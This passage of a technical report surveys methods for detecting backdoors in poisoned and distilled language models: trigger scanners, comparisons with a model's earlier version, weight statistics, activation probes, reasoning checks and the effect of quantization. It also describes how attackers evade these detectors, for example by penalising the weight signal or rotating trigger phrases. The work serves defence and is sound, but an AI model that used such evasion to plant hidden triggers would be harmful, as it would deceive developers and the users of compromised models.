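| Clean weights | Prompts without the trigger | The same prompts | Most backdoors don't transfer |
| Clean weights | Prompts with parts of the trigger | The same prompts | Logits can pass on some of the backdoor |
| Clean weights | Some prompts with the trigger | The same prompts | The student often learns the backdoor |
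| A copy of the poisoned model | Prompts without the trigger | The same prompts | The backdoor stays |
| A copy of the poisoned model | Prompts with the trigger | The same prompts without it | The backdoor should fade |

The top row has exceptions, such as Wang and Zhao's nearly invisible pattern.

### Searching for triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for a trigger without any prior information about it. It relies on models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples they trained on. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, lets it continue in 510 different ways, and collects strings that keep recurring. It then puts each string in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs: the model directs little attention from the rest of the prompt to the string, it becomes unusually certain of its next tokens, and its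 answers differ from the usual ones. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed hateful sentence when triggered, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, since part of one is often enough to set off the behaviour. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%.

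Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other recent detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on most of the fixed-sentence models. BAIT is designed to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output, and ICLScan measures how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| Poisoned model | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Didn't finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
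| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did worst even though it was given the hateful sentence in advance. The comparison with BAIT may be slightly inaccurate, because its percentages fit totals of 7 and 13 models better than 6 and 12.

These figures describe triggers that are fixed strings. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran Microsoft's scanner on four other models with explicit triggers, and it flagged two. It flagged none of 18 models in which a whole task set off the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the memorisation step on a backdoor triggered by a topic, and only 1 of 512 generated texts was related to it.

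If a distilled student inherited a backdoor through logits from prompts that never contained the full trigger, it had no triggered examples to memorise, so the scanner would probably find little. The teacher did train on such examples, so a developer who has the teacher's weights should scan both models.

Scanners exist for adapters too. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks LoRA adapters for image generators by going through the whole vocabulary. It caught 96.55% of backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged 10.95% of clean ones. If 10 of 1,000 adapters on a site were poisoned, it would flag about 118, of which about 108 would be clean. A flag therefore doesn't prove that an adapter is malicious, but it is still useful to a developer who can pick another one.

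### Comparing a model with its earlier self

A developer who kept the small model's original version can look for what training changed. Sun and colleagues do this without looking inside either model. They give both versions prompts from 141 tasks and compare their probabilities for the next token. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, the difference at each position is

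½ · KL(p, m) + ½ · KL(q, m)

They pick the three tasks with the largest average difference, sample answers from both versions, and search for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the new model's answers and in none of the old one's.

The method was tested on 108 Llama models, each poisoned to include a particular name, place, animal or year when doing one kind of task. It identified the right task for 56 of them, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack succeeded at least 60% of the time. It wrongly flagged 1 of 30 clean models. Comparing the models' hidden states and attention outputs with those of the original version put the right task in the top three far less often than the method did.

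This kind of check suits repeated adverts like those in Chaudhari and colleagues' experiments, but it has several gaps. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from their list, the method passed 100 of the 108 models as clean. An attacker who rotated between five names for the same thing also evaded it. Training a model on many legitimate tasks changes it in many places, so the poisoned task can drop out of the top three. The method found 8 of 12 poisoned models when there were 20 training tasks, but at most 2 of 12 when there were 40 or 100. Checking the top ten tasks brought that back to 8, but generating the answers took 3.3 times as much computation.

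Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reads the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each word piece in the vocabulary. On its own this is nearly useless, because all fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same word pieces. Khilar therefore also fine-tunes about five clean copies and calculates

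z = (score in the suspect model − average score in the clean copies) / standard deviation in the clean copies

In two models with fewer than half a billion parameters, the word piece with the highest z was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. This check may not work as well on larger models. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector, for adapters, that separated clean adapters from poisoned ones perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than guessing at 7 billion.

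An attacker who knows the method and controls the training run can defeat it. When Khilar added a penalty to the poisoning process to keep z low, the method never found the trigger and the backdoor worked as well as before. An attacker who can reach a small model only through its teacher doesn't control the small model's training, so the method might work better on distilled students than on models from strangers. This is a guess, because Khilar tested only models fine-tuned directly on poisoned examples.

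### Activations and reasoning

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input while the model processes a prompt. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activations. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used such probes on models with planted backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes reached an AUROC above 99%, so cases where the model was about to misbehave almost always scored higher than harmless ones. Some of the probes had been trained only on generic pairs of contrasting statements that did not include the trigger.

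*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters whose backdoors made them switch from English to French or German. It separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the triggers in advance. It also found that a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour, so switching off that feature may not disable the backdoor.

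Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a developer usually doesn't have. This is a good argument against using a probe to certify a model before release. It is weaker if the developer runs the probe while people use the model, because an attacker then has to supply the trigger. Recovering an unknown trigger from activations is harder. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* did this for triggers based on meaning in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. Poison without a trigger may not look unusual inside the model. Sun and colleagues tried to use internal signals to distinguish answers with planted content from answers without it, and got an AUROC of 0.519, where 0.5 is guessing.

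Chain-of-Scrutiny, which Xi Li and others proposed in 2024, prompts a language model to reason step by step about an input and then checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. It needs no access to the model's weights. If the reasoning cites a review's mention of a broken lid and a refund but the model labels the review "positive", the mismatch suggests a trigger. A small classifier produces no reasoning, so its developer would use the check earlier, on the large model that labels the training data.

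The check should work best when an answer has to follow from evidence in the input. It could miss a recommendation for an unknown shop at the end of a summary, because the recommendation contradicts nothing. It could also miss hidden instructions like those in Fogel and colleagues' chat templates, because if a model openly follows them in its reasoning, its answer will agree with that reasoning.

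### Detectors and compressed models

Some of these checks stop working if the developer runs them on a model he has already compressed. *Quantization Blindspots* (December 2025) tested five detectors on two image classifiers, each backdoored with a white square as the trigger. At full precision, one detector caught both backdoors and the other four caught neither. After 8-bit quantization, all five missed both. The paper summarizes this as quantization cutting every method's detection rate to zero, although four of the rates were already zero.

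The detector that had worked is called Neural Cleanse. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier put every image in that class. A class that needs an unusually small change is suspicious because the search may have found the trigger. In one full-precision classifier, the attacker's class needed a change of size 215.6, while the median was 282.1. At 8 bits, the size was 27.9 for all ten classes. Ten identical results suggest that the search failed, which the paper attributes to the rounded weights giving it no useful gradients.

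The 4-bit tests support this explanation. In those tests, the researchers rounded the weights but ran the model with ordinary arithmetic, and Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor in the traffic sign classifier. It failed on the other classifier, but rounding had already cut that classifier's accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%. So a developer who has only a compressed model could try converting its weights back to ordinary numbers before running a similar detector, although one success is weak evidence that this works.

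The paper recommends scanning before quantization, which is sensible for ordinary backdoors but would miss those that compression activates. A developer also has to test the compressed model's behaviour in the exact format they will release.

### Testing teacher and student together

Once a scan has found a possible trigger, the developer will want to know where it came from, because that determines what to replace. Sumit and colleagues recommend testing the teacher and student on the same inputs with the trigger, with similar control strings, and with neither. They also recommend trying the trigger in more than one position in the prompt and training another student without the teacher.

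To make that extra student, the developer keeps the triggered examples with their bad answers and replaces the teacher's other answers with answers written by people. Replacing every answer would also remove the poison, so the developer would learn nothing from the test. Small models need only modest computing power for this. Sumit and colleagues ran their Qwen and Llama experiments on a single consumer graphics card.

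In the table, a model "reacts" if it shows the behaviour much more often with the exact trigger than with the control strings or no trigger:

| Teacher | Distilled student | Student without the teacher | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts | Reacts | Doesn't react | The student needed the teacher to learn the backdoor | Replace the teacher and all its answers |
| Reacts | Reacts | Reacts | The bad examples are enough by themselves | Delete them or get new answers from a clean source |
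| Doesn't react | Reacts | Reacts | Someone poisoned the data separately | Clean the data and check its source |
| Doesn't react | Reacts | Doesn't react | The backdoor may be dormant in the teacher | Test the teacher with other prompts and positions |
| Reacts | Doesn't react | Doesn't react | The backdoor didn't transfer, or the test missed it | Repeat with the trigger in other positions |

The top row doesn't prove that the teacher's own backdoor passed to the student. The teacher's clean answers may only have made the poisoned examples easier to learn, as seems to have happened with the Qwen student.

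The choice of control strings can change how selective a backdoor appears. In one experiment, Sumit and colleagues used a whole sentence as the trigger, a polite request to bear in mind a circumstance outside the conversation, and compared it with other polite requests of the same length. The teacher refused 92.7 percentage points more often with the trigger than with requests about how to word the answer, but only 17.1 points more often than with requests about other outside circumstances. For the student, the gaps were 69.2 and 10.7 points. A developer who tried only the first kind of control would conclude that users had to type one exact sentence to set off the backdoor, when many harmless requests would do it.
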